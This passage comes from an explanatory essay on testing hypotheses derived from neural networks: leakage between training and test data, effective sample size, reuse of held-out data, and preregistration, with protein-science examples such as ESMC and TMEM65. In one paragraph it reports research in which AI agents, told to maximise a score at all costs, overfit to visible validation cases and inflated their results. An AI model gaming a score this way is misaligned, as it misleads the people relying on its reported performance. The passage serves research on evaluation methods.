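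An equation can also predict new data well without being the true law. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) extracted equations from a network trained on a single trajectory of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Averaged over 200 new trajectories, the equations predicted much better than the network, although they differed from the true Lorenz equations. Some extracted equations are also too long for a reader to make much sense of. In *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) modelled how strongly molecules stick to metal surfaces. Their most accurate formula had 1,912 coefficients and correction terms. A version with 801 raised the error from 0.23 to 0.27 electronvolts, and they had to prune it further before a person could interpret it.

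### An invented example, in degrees Celsius

Most readouts are labels, so the analyst has to supply the numbers for a prediction. Protein models offer a realistic case. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) reports that probes using features in the protein model ESM-2 could identify known determinants of heat stability. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

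An analyst finds a feature that is strongest at a few positions in each heat-tolerant protein, and she labels it "stabilising position". The label goes beyond her evidence, because the model was trained on sequences without temperature data. In the protein structures, she sees that the feature is mostly active at large, water-avoiding amino acids that are buried deep inside the protein and touch at least three separate stretches of the chain. She writes this down as a rule, so that a colleague who has a structure but not the network can mark the same positions. On proteins from families she has not looked at, the feature is active at 80% of the positions that fit the rule, but the rule covers only 70% of the positions where the feature is active. The hypothesis therefore leaves out the other 30%, and it also leaves out the feature's strength, because a position either fits the rule or doesn't.

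Next she chooses to measure each protein's melting temperature, the temperature at which half its copies have unfolded. She can measure it with a dye that glows as the protein unfolds. She will replace amino acids with alanine, a small amino acid, and record how far the melting temperature falls. Her population is 100 small bacterial proteins. In each, she will alter one marked position and, in a separate copy, one unmarked position that has the same amino acid buried equally deep. "Stabilising" now means resisting heat in a test tube, so the claim no longer covers stability inside a living cell. It also no longer covers human proteins.

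The feature's strength is not measured in degrees, so she cannot use it alone to predict how large the difference should be. She takes the size from 40 published mutations, where those at marked positions lowered the melting temperature by 4 °C more than those at unmarked ones, and she keeps those proteins out of the test. If the prediction gets the size right, that would therefore be partly due to the published data. As a baseline, she repeats the test with the position in each protein that has changed least in evolution, which can be found without a network.

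She now predicts that, in these 100 proteins, altering the marked position will lower the melting temperature by 2 to 6 °C more, on average, than altering its unmarked partner. The prediction fails if the average difference falls outside that range.

Suppose the difference varies from protein to protein with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The average over *n* proteins then has a standard error of 5/√*n* °C, or 0.5 °C for 100 proteins. Suppose also that the hypothesis is wrong, and the true average difference is just 1 °C, because marked positions happen to lie slightly nearer the centre of the protein. The table compares her rule with a weaker one that requires only a difference significantly above zero at the 5% level.

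| Proteins tested | True difference 1 °C: passes "above zero" | True difference 1 °C: passes "2 to 6 °C" | True difference 4 °C: passes "2 to 6 °C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26% | 16% | 95% |
| 100 | 64% | 2% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | under 1% | over 99% |

With more data, the wrong hypothesis becomes more likely to pass the weaker rule and less likely to pass her rule, as Meehl's argument implies. In the terms of the previous section, her test is severe against a difference of 1 °C but much less severe against a difference of 1.9 °C, which would pass about 42% of the time with 100 proteins.

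The failure rule also has to cover the altered proteins that will not fold at all and so will have no melting temperature. Dropping them would remove the most damaging mutations from the average, so she decides in advance to count them as melting at 25 °C, the bottom of the instrument's range.

Meehl points out that a prediction follows from a theory only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false. Here the analyst assumes, among other things, that the dye indicates unfolding correctly. She adds ten mutations whose effects are already known and states that the run will count for or against her rule only if their measured effects are within 1 °C of the published values. If they are and the average difference is 1.3 °C, her rule about bacterial proteins has failed. The feature might still mark stabilising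 positions among the 30% that her rule left out, but that would be a new hypothesis that needs testing on new proteins.

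## When is held-out data really new to the model?

In the melting-temperature example, the analyst left the proteins with published mutations out of her test. She did not check whether any of the 100 test proteins were close relatives of the ones she left out, or whether the network had trained on their sequences. Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model or the analyst before the test, and it can happen even if no record appears on both sides of the split.

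Leakage is common. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected published critiques of machine-learning studies and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their online list later reached 648 papers in 30 fields. It includes only papers in which someone looked for leakage and found it, so it can't be used to estimate how often leakage occurs. Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed studies that tried to predict civil wars. Several had reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression, an older and simpler method, but most of the advantage disappeared when the errors were corrected. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together.

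### Copies, relatives and neighbours

The simplest way held-out data can fail to be new is by repeating examples from the training data. LIT-PCBA is a popular test for programs that search large collections of molecules for those likely to bind a given protein.

*Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) found severe leakage, repeated molecules and many near-copies in the benchmark. The copies inflated the scores of programs that had, in effect, already been given the answers. Exact copies, at least, are easy to remove once someone looks for them.

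Related sequences are harder to deal with. Proteins descend from common ancestors, as do genomes, so a random split puts members of most families on both sides, and a model can answer correctly by recognising that a test protein resembles one it was trained on. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*. They trained a simple classifier on sparse autoencoder features from ESMC, a large protein model, using 3,894 microbial enzymes. They then used it to predict which of 161 types of reaction each of 974 other enzymes carries out. Given only which features were most active, the classifier was right 78.9% of the time.

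However, the split was random, and BLASTp, a standard program for finding similar sequences, found a relative in the training set for all but 123 of the test enzymes. Copying the relative's label gave the right answer for about 784 of the other 851 (92%), so a program could get most of the test right using sequence similarity alone. A version of the classifier that also used the features' strengths reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for BLASTp, but that lead could come entirely from the 123 enzymes for which BLASTp found no relative.

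The results without close relatives are more informative. For the 123 enzymes, the right answer was among the classifier's top five guesses 62.1% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the whole test set. When the researchers held out entire reaction types and asked only which of seven broad classes each enzyme belonged to, the features gave the right class 47.7% of the time. The paper compares this with 14.3% for random guessing, but always naming the largest class would be a stronger baseline, right about 23% of the time if the held-out enzymes were distributed like the full dataset. A baseline that used short stretches of sequence was right 26.6% of the time. The features seem to carry information about function beyond family resemblance, but much less than the headline accuracy suggests.

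Some of BLASTp's success may also be circular. Many of the functions listed in protein databases were never measured in that protein, because curators or programs copied the label from a similar one. If a test label was copied from a relative in the training set, a model can score well by reproducing the copying rule, including its mistakes. Anyone who checks a readout against a database should keep only the labels based on an experiment with that protein.

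Shared ancestry is a problem even when the test doesn't use the network. Suppose the analyst with the zinc-binding feature checks her claim on 200 new proteins, all descended from one ancestor that had the pattern and bound zinc. Nearly all 200 will have the pattern and bind zinc, even if the pattern does nothing to hold the metal, because they inherited both traits.

Proteins with quite different sequences can also have similar binding pockets, the hollows where small molecules attach. This matters for PDBbind, a collection of protein structures with bound molecules (ligands) and measured binding strengths. Most machine-learning programs that score possible drugs are trained on it and usually tested on a "core set" from the same collection. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023) warned that proteins and ligands in the training and test sets were often too similar to show whether the new programs improved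 on older ones.

*Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (2025) measured the effect of overlap between training and test data by retraining models without it. The researchers compared complexes by protein structure, ligand chemistry and how the ligand sits in the pocket, and found close matches in the training data for nearly half of the test complexes. They removed these matches, along with many repeats within the training data, to create PDBbind CleanSplit. Leading models scored much worse after retraining on it. A smaller training set can lower accuracy by itself, but the researchers' own model, GEMS, still scored well when trained on the same data, so size was probably not the main reason. Researchers still use the old splits, and Wei, Lu and colleagues (2026) complain in *HonestAffinity* that this makes progress in the field hard to interpret.

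Records can also resemble each other for non-biological reasons, because samples from the same laboratory, scanner or batch share small technical quirks. If a hospital processes most of its patients' blood in March and most of its healthy volunteers' blood in June, anything that changed in between will help separate the two groups. A random split will not reveal this problem, just as it did not reveal the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays.

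### A thousand proteins that count as 95

Links between training and test data tend to raise the score, while links among the test data make the score look more precise than it is.

Suppose a test set has *n* proteins in families of *m*, and the results for any two members of a family have a correlation of *r*. If all the results were independent, their average would have a variance of *σ*²/*n*, where *σ*² is the variance of a single result. The correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, because each protein has *m* − 1 relatives whose results partly repeat its own. The test is therefore only as precise as one with this many independent proteins:

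effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

For 1,000 proteins in families of 20, with a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000 / 10.5, or about 95.

If a claim holds for 80% of the 1,000 proteins, treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 77.5% to 82.5%. With an effective sample size of 95, the interval runs from 72% to 88%. A rival claim known to hold 75% of the time would look clearly worse by the first calculation but not by the second.

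Measuring more proteins from the same families adds little. The 1,000 proteins come from 50 families, and raising the number in each family from 20 to 100 would give 5,000 proteins but an effective sample size of only 99. Adding still more relatives could not raise it above 100. One protein from each of 200 unrelated families would give an effective sample size of 200.

The same arithmetic applies to cells from one donor or patients from one hospital. An experiment on 1,000 cells from each of six donors has 6,000 measurements, but they count as only about 59 independent ones if the correlation between cells from the same donor is just 0.1. The right value of *r* depends on what the analyst measures, so sequence similarity can't replace it. Nearly all members of a protein family may have the same fold, for example, but differ considerably in melting temperature. The formula assumes groups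 of equal size, and a few very large families would make the effective sample even smaller.

None of this corrects a score that leakage has inflated. If the model learned from relatives of every test protein, using the effective sample size gives the right margin of error, but the score is still too high.

### What the model saw before the split

Researchers can only hold out data they have, but many scientific networks start from a foundation model that its developers had already trained on a vast and varied collection. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* describes the training data for ESMC as protein sequences from three large databases, grouped into about 2.5 billion clusters at 70% sequence identity. Grouping limits repetition but does not hold out any sequences. A known protein that a researcher holds out today is therefore probably in the training data already, or has relatives there.

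Pretraining of this kind uses sequences without function labels, so it is not obviously leakage. Szymborski and Emad (2026), in *A flaw in using pretrained protein language models in protein-protein interaction inference*, tested this by training small protein language models with and without the proteins later used in the test, then using the models to help predict which pairs of proteins interact. Scores were higher when pretraining had included the test proteins, even though it included no information about which pairs interact. The inflation did not necessarily carry over to other tasks, such as predicting keywords for single proteins. This is a reason for some caution about GEMS, which takes part of its input from pretrained language models, because CleanSplit removes similar complexes only from the binding data and not from the collections on which those language models trained.

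When testing a hypothesis read out of a network, it helps to ask separately whether the inputs and the measurements are new to the network. If the hypothesis is that two positions in a family of proteins tend to change together, the sequences themselves are the evidence. A network trained on those sequences may have learned a pattern that arose by chance in that collection, and the same sequences will then appear to confirm it. If the hypothesis is about melting temperatures that nobody has measured, measuring them provides new evidence even if the network trained on every sequence.

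Training on another model's predictions makes it harder to trace what data a model has learned from. Latent Space's *ESM*, the notes to a podcast about Biohub's models, says that the models' training data include a set made with AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. A network trained on AlphaFold2's predictions learns indirectly from the experimental structures behind them. Its real cutoff date is therefore the latest date among its own training data and the data behind those predictions. Agreement between a model and another trained on its predictions is also weak evidence, since the second may have learned the first's mistakes.

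A model trained on text may have the published answer in its training data. A language model that names the function of an obscure protein, for example, may be repeating a paper. The same problem can affect readouts from a scientific network that never trained on text, if a language model wrote the feature descriptions. A description that looks like an inference from a feature's activity may be based partly on the literature. Testing it on a finding published after the language model's cutoff date helps, but a preprint or conference abstract may have reported the finding before the cutoff.

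### TMEM65 and the ESM Atlas

In May 2026, Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, released the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* explains that the map groups proteins by similarity in ESMC's features, not by sequence alone. In an interview for Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Biohub's Sal Candido gave TMEM65, a protein in the inner membrane of mitochondria, as an example of what the Atlas can do. He said the protein's function had been unknown, and the Atlas revealed similarities to proteins that carry ions across the membranes of cell compartments. Recent studies, he said, had "since confirmed" the connection by identifying TMEM65 as a sodium–calcium exchanger, which moves calcium out of mitochondria in return for sodium.

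"Since" suggests that the readout came first, but the public dates do not establish this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Researchers identify the main channel for calcium entering mitochondria; TMEM65 comes up as a candidate for calcium uptake |
| 2023 | A preprint reports that TMEM65 is essential for regulating calcium export |
| December 2024 | Date in the name of an early ESMC model |
| 2025 | Three journal papers link TMEM65 to calcium export, and one reports that the purified protein works as an exchanger |
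| April 2026 | A study of mice without TMEM65 confirms its role in calcium export |
| May 2026 | Biohub releases the ESM Atlas |

Whether the experiments count as new depends on who or what they are supposed to be new to. They were new to ESMC, which learned from sequences alone and so had no access even to the preprint *TMEM65 regulates NCLX-dependent mitochondrial calcium efflux* (2023). But sequences contain clues to function. Zhang, Parry and colleagues note in *Loss of TMEM65 in mice causes mitochondrial disease mediated by mitochondrial Ca2+* (2026) that TMEM65 has a motif typical of membrane channels, and that many of its counterparts outside the animal kingdom have a calcium-binding segment. They found those counterparts with an ordinary database of related genes. There is nothing wrong with a network using such clues, but their presence weakens Candido's suggestion that traditional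 sequence searches could not have reached this kind of result. A fair test would have included such a search for comparison.

The automated pipeline that wrote the feature descriptions may have had access to the experimental results. According to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the pipeline mapped features onto known biology in protein databases, and Hu, Cheng and colleagues identify its language model as GPT-5. If the databases or GPT-5's training text included the calcium findings, and TMEM65 was among the examples for a feature, those findings could have influenced the feature's description. This may well not have happened, since thousands of better-known transporters could have supplied the same words. Biohub could check by removing TMEM65 and its relatives from the databases and regenerating the descriptions with a language model whose training ended before the preprint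 appeared.

The analysts could certainly have known what TMEM65 does. Its link to calcium export had been public for more than two years when the Atlas came out, and the finding that it is itself an exchanger dates from 2025. Candido said his team built ESMC about a year and a half before the interview and had been studying it since, so somebody may have noticed the resemblance before the 2025 papers. But he gave no date for the analysis and mentioned no record of a prediction. He also did not say how many poorly understood proteins the team looked at before choosing this one as an example.

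The claim was not very risky either. "Similar to ion transporters" covers many kinds of protein, and it is a natural guess for a protein embedded in a mitochondrial membrane. The experiments support a more specific role, which biologists still debate. Affinage's *TMEM65* (2026), a machine-written summary of the literature, lists one 2025 paper in which TMEM65 needs a partner protein called NCLX to increase calcium export, and another in which purified TMEM65 exchanges sodium for calcium in artificial membranes. Vetralla, Kahsay and colleagues also found that TMEM65's effect did not depend on NCLX (*TMEM65-dependent Ca2+ extrusion safeguards mitochondrial homeostasis*, 2025). Zhang, Han and colleagues later showed that NCLX can itself exchange calcium for sodium and several other ions, and described the debate over its role as ongoing (*Molecular mechanisms of mitochondrial Ca2+ exchanger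 NCLX*, July 2026).

The readout agrees with what biologists now know about TMEM65, which is mildly encouraging, but it was not a prospective test. The Atlas would make such a test fairly easy to set up. Biohub could draw a random sample of uncharacterised proteins and publish dated predictions of their functions alongside the best guesses from a sequence search. Laboratories could then measure the functions without knowing which method had made which prediction.

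### Choosing a split

Researchers have several ways to make held-out data newer, and each deals with only some of the routes.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep whole families on one side | Duplicates and close relatives | Distant relatives, similar pockets, shared batches, pretraining |
| Test only on records after a cutoff date | Answers published before that date | New records that closely resemble old ones |
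| Report results by similarity to the training data | Shows how far success depends on resemblance | Any resemblance that the chosen measure does not detect |
| Make new measurements | Answers already known to the model or the analyst | Familiar inputs, shared laboratory quirks |

How well splitting by family works depends on how a family is defined. *Revealing data leakage in protein interaction benchmarks* found that the usual methods, based on sequence similarity or descriptive information about the proteins, still caused major leakage in tasks involving protein complexes. Two complexes can have nearly identical binding surfaces even when the rest of their sequences differ.

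A cutoff date is easy to apply, but a protein structure published after it may still resemble those in the training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a benchmark called Runs N' Poses. They collected 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after the training cutoff of four models that predict how a protein and a ligand fit together: AlphaFold 3, Protenix, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They then scored each complex by its similarity to the training data. Accuracy fell significantly as similarity fell, according to a review of the work on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints. Morehead and Cheng (2024) had similarly found with their own benchmark that AlphaFold 3 still had difficulty with new binding poses.

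A model's overall score depends on how many of the test complexes resemble its training data. Polaris' version of *Runs N' Poses* has 2,073 complexes, all released after 30 September 2021, and leaves out those whose ligands have more than 100 similar counterparts in the training data. Even so, 1,169 complexes score at least 60 out of 100 for similarity, and only 182 score below 30. If a model placed 85% of the ligands correctly when similarity was at least 60, and 30% when it was lower, its overall score would be 61%, but the 30% would be the relevant figure for someone designing a drug for an unfamiliar pocket.

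Reporting results by similarity band avoids this, at the cost of small numbers where they matter most. The lowest band in the Polaris version has 76 complexes, so a success rate of 30% there would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 40%, and a wider one if some of the complexes are related. The measure of similarity can also mislead. When Hu, Cheng and colleagues compared enzymes by their shared three-letter stretches of sequence, 594 of the test enzymes fell into the band least like the training set, yet BLASTp had found a relative there for every one of them. (The classifier's accuracies by band also average about 70%, which is hard to reconcile with the 88.5% reported overall.)

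New measurements are the best protection against testing a hypothesis on answers that somebody already knows. They are especially useful for testing readouts because they are new to both the analyst and the network, at least until the analyst reuses them. But a new melting temperature for the hundredth protein in a well-studied family may be easy to guess from the other ninety-nine. The analyst therefore still has to choose unfamiliar proteins and, ideally, have them measured by a laboratory that did not supply the original data.

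When a developer does not disclose the training data, outsiders cannot split the data by family or measure similarity to the training set. A stated cutoff date helps, but it may not cover later fine-tuning or data generated by another model. Downloadable weights give a firmer date, because a saved copy does not change after the download. A model that runs only on its developer's servers may change without notice, and if it can search the web, it may find a paper published the day before. It is then safest to fix the predictions before the measurements exist, or at least before anyone outside the laboratory can see them, as CASP does with unpublished protein structures.

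This still does not show whether the test cases resemble something in the undisclosed data. The analyst can partly check this by comparing her hypothesis with a simple lookup that finds the most similar case in the public databases for each new case and copies its answer. If her hypothesis does no better than the lookup, resemblance to known cases may explain its success. If it does clearly better, resemblance to public data is a less likely explanation, although a private collection might contain a closer match.

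## How often can the same held-out data be used?

Suppose the analyst tests her rule about stabilising positions on the 100 bacterial proteins and gets an average difference of 1.3 °C, below the 2 °C she needed. She looks for something the worst cases have in common, considers 20 plausible exceptions, such as "not near the end of the chain", each of which would exclude 20 proteins, and adopts the one that raises the average most. Even if none of the exceptions has anything to do with heat, the average will typically rise to about 1.8 °C, given the spread of 5 °C assumed earlier. A second round of exceptions brings it to about 2.4 °C, and the rule passes. The revised rule would do no better than the original on new proteins.

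The measurements were new to the network and to the analyst when she first looked at them, but she contaminated them by letting the first result shape the hypothesis she tested next. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) is one of many works that call this "double-dipping". Double-dipping can look like ordinary diligence. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) describe a researcher whose model of teenage depression does worse than expected on the test set. The researcher suspects overfitting, applies a standard remedy and tests again on the same data. The remedy may be a good one, but the second score is no longer an unbiased estimate of the model's performance.

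### How fast the error grows

Let a question be anything whose answer is an average over the test cases, such as the share of cases that a rule gets right. The error is the gap between that average and the true one in the population. For *k* questions that the analyst fixed before seeing any of the *n* cases, a standard inequality gives

P(some answer is off by more than *ε*) ≤ 2*k* · e^(−2*ε*²*n*)

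Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives *ε* = √(ln(40*k*) / (2*n*)), so the error grows only as the square root of (log *k*)/*n*. HypotheSAEs fixed all 20 of its labels before using the held-out texts to test them, so this case applies to them.

If the questions can depend on earlier answers, the worst-case error grows as the square root of *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of questions and *n* is the number of held-out cases, according to Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. An analyst who goes from 100 questions to 10,000 at the same accuracy then needs up to a hundred times as many cases, compared with twice as many if she fixes the questions beforehand.

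### Five hundred worthless features

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who overfits to held-out data by using it to choose features. The simulation had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least 1/√*n* in size, where *n* is the number of cases in each set. She then built a classifier that predicted each label by a vote of up to 500 of these features. It was right over 63% of the time on the held-out set and 50% of the time on fresh data.

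A short calculation gives the 63%. About one feature in twenty passes both checks by chance, which leaves roughly 500. Their correlation with the held-out labels averages about 1.5/√*n*, or 0.015. The sum of the 500 features therefore has a mean of about 7.6 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of about √500, or 22.4. The mean is 0.34 standard deviations above zero, so a normal variable with these values is positive 63% of the time. In general, the mean grows in proportion to *k*/√*n* and the standard deviation to √*k*, so their ratio grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*).

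The table compares the margin of error for questions fixed beforehand with the typical inflation when an analyst asks about *k* worthless features, reverses those that disagree with the test labels, and combines them all.

| Test cases | Questions | 95% margin, all fixed beforehand | Inflation from combining the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.0 points | 3 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.3 points | 10 points |
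| 100 | 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 100 | 20 points | 29 points |

The analyst in this experiment could have listed her questions about single features in advance, since only the last step, building the classifier, depended on the answers. Someone reading features out of a medical network could make the same mistake by keeping the features that "replicate" in held-out patients, combining them into a risk score, and reporting the score's accuracy in those same patients.

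### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. She can do whatever she likes with the training set, but she can consult the holdout only through the program, which works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a question whose answer is an average between 0 and 1.
2. The program computes the answer on the training set and on the holdout.
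3. It compares the gap between the two answers with a threshold, such as 0.04, to which it has added random noise.
4. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout value with noise added, and takes one from a budget fixed at the start.
6. When the budget is spent, it stops answering.

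The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. It ensures that replacing any one held-out case would barely change the probability of any answer. The answers therefore reveal little about the quirks of particular cases, so the analyst can't fit her hypothesis to them. The number of held-out cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but it grows faster with the budget. She can therefore ask a great many questions as long as few of them expose a pattern that holds only in the training set.

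In the experiment with random features, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting, and the accuracy it reported was off by at most about 0.04. When the researchers made 20 of the features weakly informative, she still found a good classifier. But the researchers used less noise than their proof requires. Taken literally, the theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out cases to answer 100 questions to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. If the analyst fixed the same 100 questions in advance, 415 cases would be enough.

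### The Ladder

Competitions need less than this, because entrants mainly want to know whether they have beaten their previous best. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that announces a new, rounded score only if it beats the old one by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.01 allows at most about 100 announcements, however many entries there are. This limits how many different sequences of answers an entrant could receive, and therefore how many different entries they could submit in response. With *k* entries and *n* held-out cases, the worst-case error grows as the cube root of (log *k*)/*n*. Halving it takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many when the questions are fixed beforehand.

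Blum and Hardt attacked an ordinary leaderboard and the Ladder by submitting random answers and combining those that scored well. With 4,000 test labels, the ordinary leaderboard soon reported a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's was only slightly too high. But on 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards were nearly the same. Blum and Hardt suggested that this was because people who use a test set only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats the last one are in effect already running the Ladder.

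### Kaggle and ImageNet

In 2019 two studies tested whether years of reuse had made popular test sets unreliable. One of them, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 Kaggle competitions, some with tens of thousands of entries. Kaggle scores each entry on a public part of the test set during the competition and keeps the score on a private part secret until the end, so a large gap between the two scores would be a sign of overfitting. The study found little overfitting, with an effect typically below one percentage point even among the best entries.

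Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by accuracy. Five of these had unusually large gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. Three had a public or private test set of only 90, 100 or 209 cases, and the fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. The researchers did not count these as overfitting through reuse, since small sets also give noisy scores. They tentatively suggested a minimum of 10,000 test cases.

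Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two image collections by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on the smaller CIFAR-10. This looks like the damage that theory predicts, but the pattern was wrong for it. Later models had had more chance to adapt to the old test set, so their advantage should have shrunk on the new one. Instead it grew:

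new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points (ImageNet)

The order of the models hardly changed either. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by using only the easiest candidate images. Similarly, a claim read out of a network may do worse in a new cohort because the population is different rather than because the claim was overfitted to the old cohort.

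Feldman and colleagues found that ImageNet's 1,000 categories are part of the explanation. A wrong guess about a yes-or-no label reveals the right answer, whereas a wrong guess among 1,000 categories leaves 999 possibilities. Their best attempt to overfit ImageNet's held-out data raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points after 5,000 queries.

### Later tests

More recent work also mostly finds that reuse does limited harm to large benchmarks. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches for the best training settings and found no overfitting to the validation data in about 60% of them. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing the settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Using the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0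 to 1.6 points on a much smaller language task, and the ranking of models barely changed. But each of their searches picked the best of 30 settings drawn at random, without using earlier scores to decide what to try next. This is close to the mild case, in which the questions are fixed beforehand. Fregonara and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call random search a weak test of adaptive reuse.

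AI agents do respond to earlier scores. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents improve models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds and saw no overfitting. Another agent then compressed each successful strategy into at most 32 tokens, or word fragments. A fresh agent given only this summary and the training data came within 5% of the original result in 38 of 41 cases. A strategy that fits into 32 tokens can't contain much about the quirks of thousands of test cases. Agents did as well when they learned only whether each attempt had improved on the best so far.

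The result changed when the researchers let agents see the individual validation cases and told them to maximise the score at all costs. The validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A fresh agent given a short summary could not reproduce the gains.

A series of changes can improve a model overall even when many of the individual changes do not help. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model propose changes to a classifier of forest types for 200 rounds, always judging them on the same 2,000 cases. The simplest rule, which accepted the best-scoring change in each round, improved true accuracy by 7.0 points and overstated the gain by only 0.4 points, but 75 of its roughly 390 accepted changes (19%) did not help. Sun and colleagues' own method tells the language model only which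 change, if any, was accepted, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. It made the same overall progress without accepting any changes that did not help. However, an ordinary significance test applied to each change cut the number of unhelpful changes from 75 to 4, so most of them came from the simplest rule's lack of any statistical test.

A few useless changes among many good ones may not matter to someone building a classifier, but an error rate of one in five would be serious for someone testing readouts, because each accepted change is then a claim about nature.

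### Why small scientific samples have less protection

The studies with reassuring results mostly used thousands of test cases, but a scientist may have only 100 patients. By the √(*k*/*n*) rule, asking ten questions of 100 patients can cause as much overfitting as asking 1,000 questions of 10,000. The outcome is also often yes or no, such as whether a patient has the disease, so the scientist lacks the protection that many categories provide. Related cases increase the risk further, because 4,000 brain recordings from seven people are equivalent to far fewer independent recordings.

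Scientists also tend to look at individual cases. Kaggle entrants usually see only a score, but the analyst with the proteins could see which ones had failed and write exceptions for them. Hiding those details would help, though not enough with a small sample. Suppose she learns only "pass" or "fail" in each of ten rounds. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers, so she could end up with at most 1,024 different hypotheses. A margin of error that covers all of them, as if they had been fixed in advance, is 2.3 percentage points with 10,000 cases and 23 with 100. Adding noise to the answers wouldn't solve the problem either, because enough noise to hide the quirks of 100 patients would usually hide the effect as well.

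### Opening the set once

With a small sample, it is usually better to keep the test set locked away until the end, in what the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls a "vault". The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan did this with one data set, and some interpretability researchers have used code to seal theirs. The analyst can still test many claims, as long as she chooses them all before opening the vault. With 200 patients, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for one claim and 14 for 50 claims tested together.

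A researcher who expects to revise her hypothesis once or twice can divide the held-out data and test each version on a different part. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting the data or using a reusable holdout when there are few rounds of revision, and adding noise to every answer when there are many. Splitting makes each estimate less precise. For a rule that is right 80% of the time, 300 patients give a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, while each of three sets of 100 gives about 8.

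A reusable holdout makes more sense when there are tens of thousands of independent cases and the analyst needs frequent feedback, for instance while screening thousands of feature descriptions. She can still keep a separate set for the final claims, as Kaggle does for its private scores. A public dataset may not be suitable as the final set even if she has never opened it, because she may have chosen her hypothesis after reading papers that used it. Once she has opened the final set, she can search it for new hypotheses, but she will need other data to test them.

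## How can exploratory interpretability work be preregistered?

Locking away the test data protects them only if the analyst has also decided how to analyse them. Otherwise, she will choose which layer of the network to read, how active a feature must be to count, and which cases to leave out after she has seen the results. With preregistration, she makes these choices beforehand. Medical researchers and psychologists developed preregistration for studies that start with a hypothesis, but someone reading features out of a network usually has no hypothesis until she has looked at a lot of data.

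### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even a researcher who runs only one test, rather than running many and reporting the best, can go wrong if she would have run a different test had the data looked different. They imagine a theory that Democrats do better on a maths test about health care and Republicans on one about the military. The researcher could count the pattern as support if it appeared only among men, because men are more ideological, or only among women, because women are more sensitive to context. Either choice is reasonable, but her p-value is valid only if she would have run the same test whatever the data showed.

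The paths multiply quickly when the data pass through a network. Suppose the network has 12 layers, and the analyst can train a sparse autoencoder with 3 dictionary sizes (the number of features in its list) and 3 sparsity settings (how hard training pushes the features towards zero). She can count a feature as active above any of 5 thresholds, and use any of 4 metrics to measure how well it matches the outcome. That gives

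12 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 2,160 analyses

before she has excluded a single case. If there is nothing to find, about 108 of them will pass at the 5% level on average. They overlap heavily, so they are not 2,160 separate chances to be wrong.

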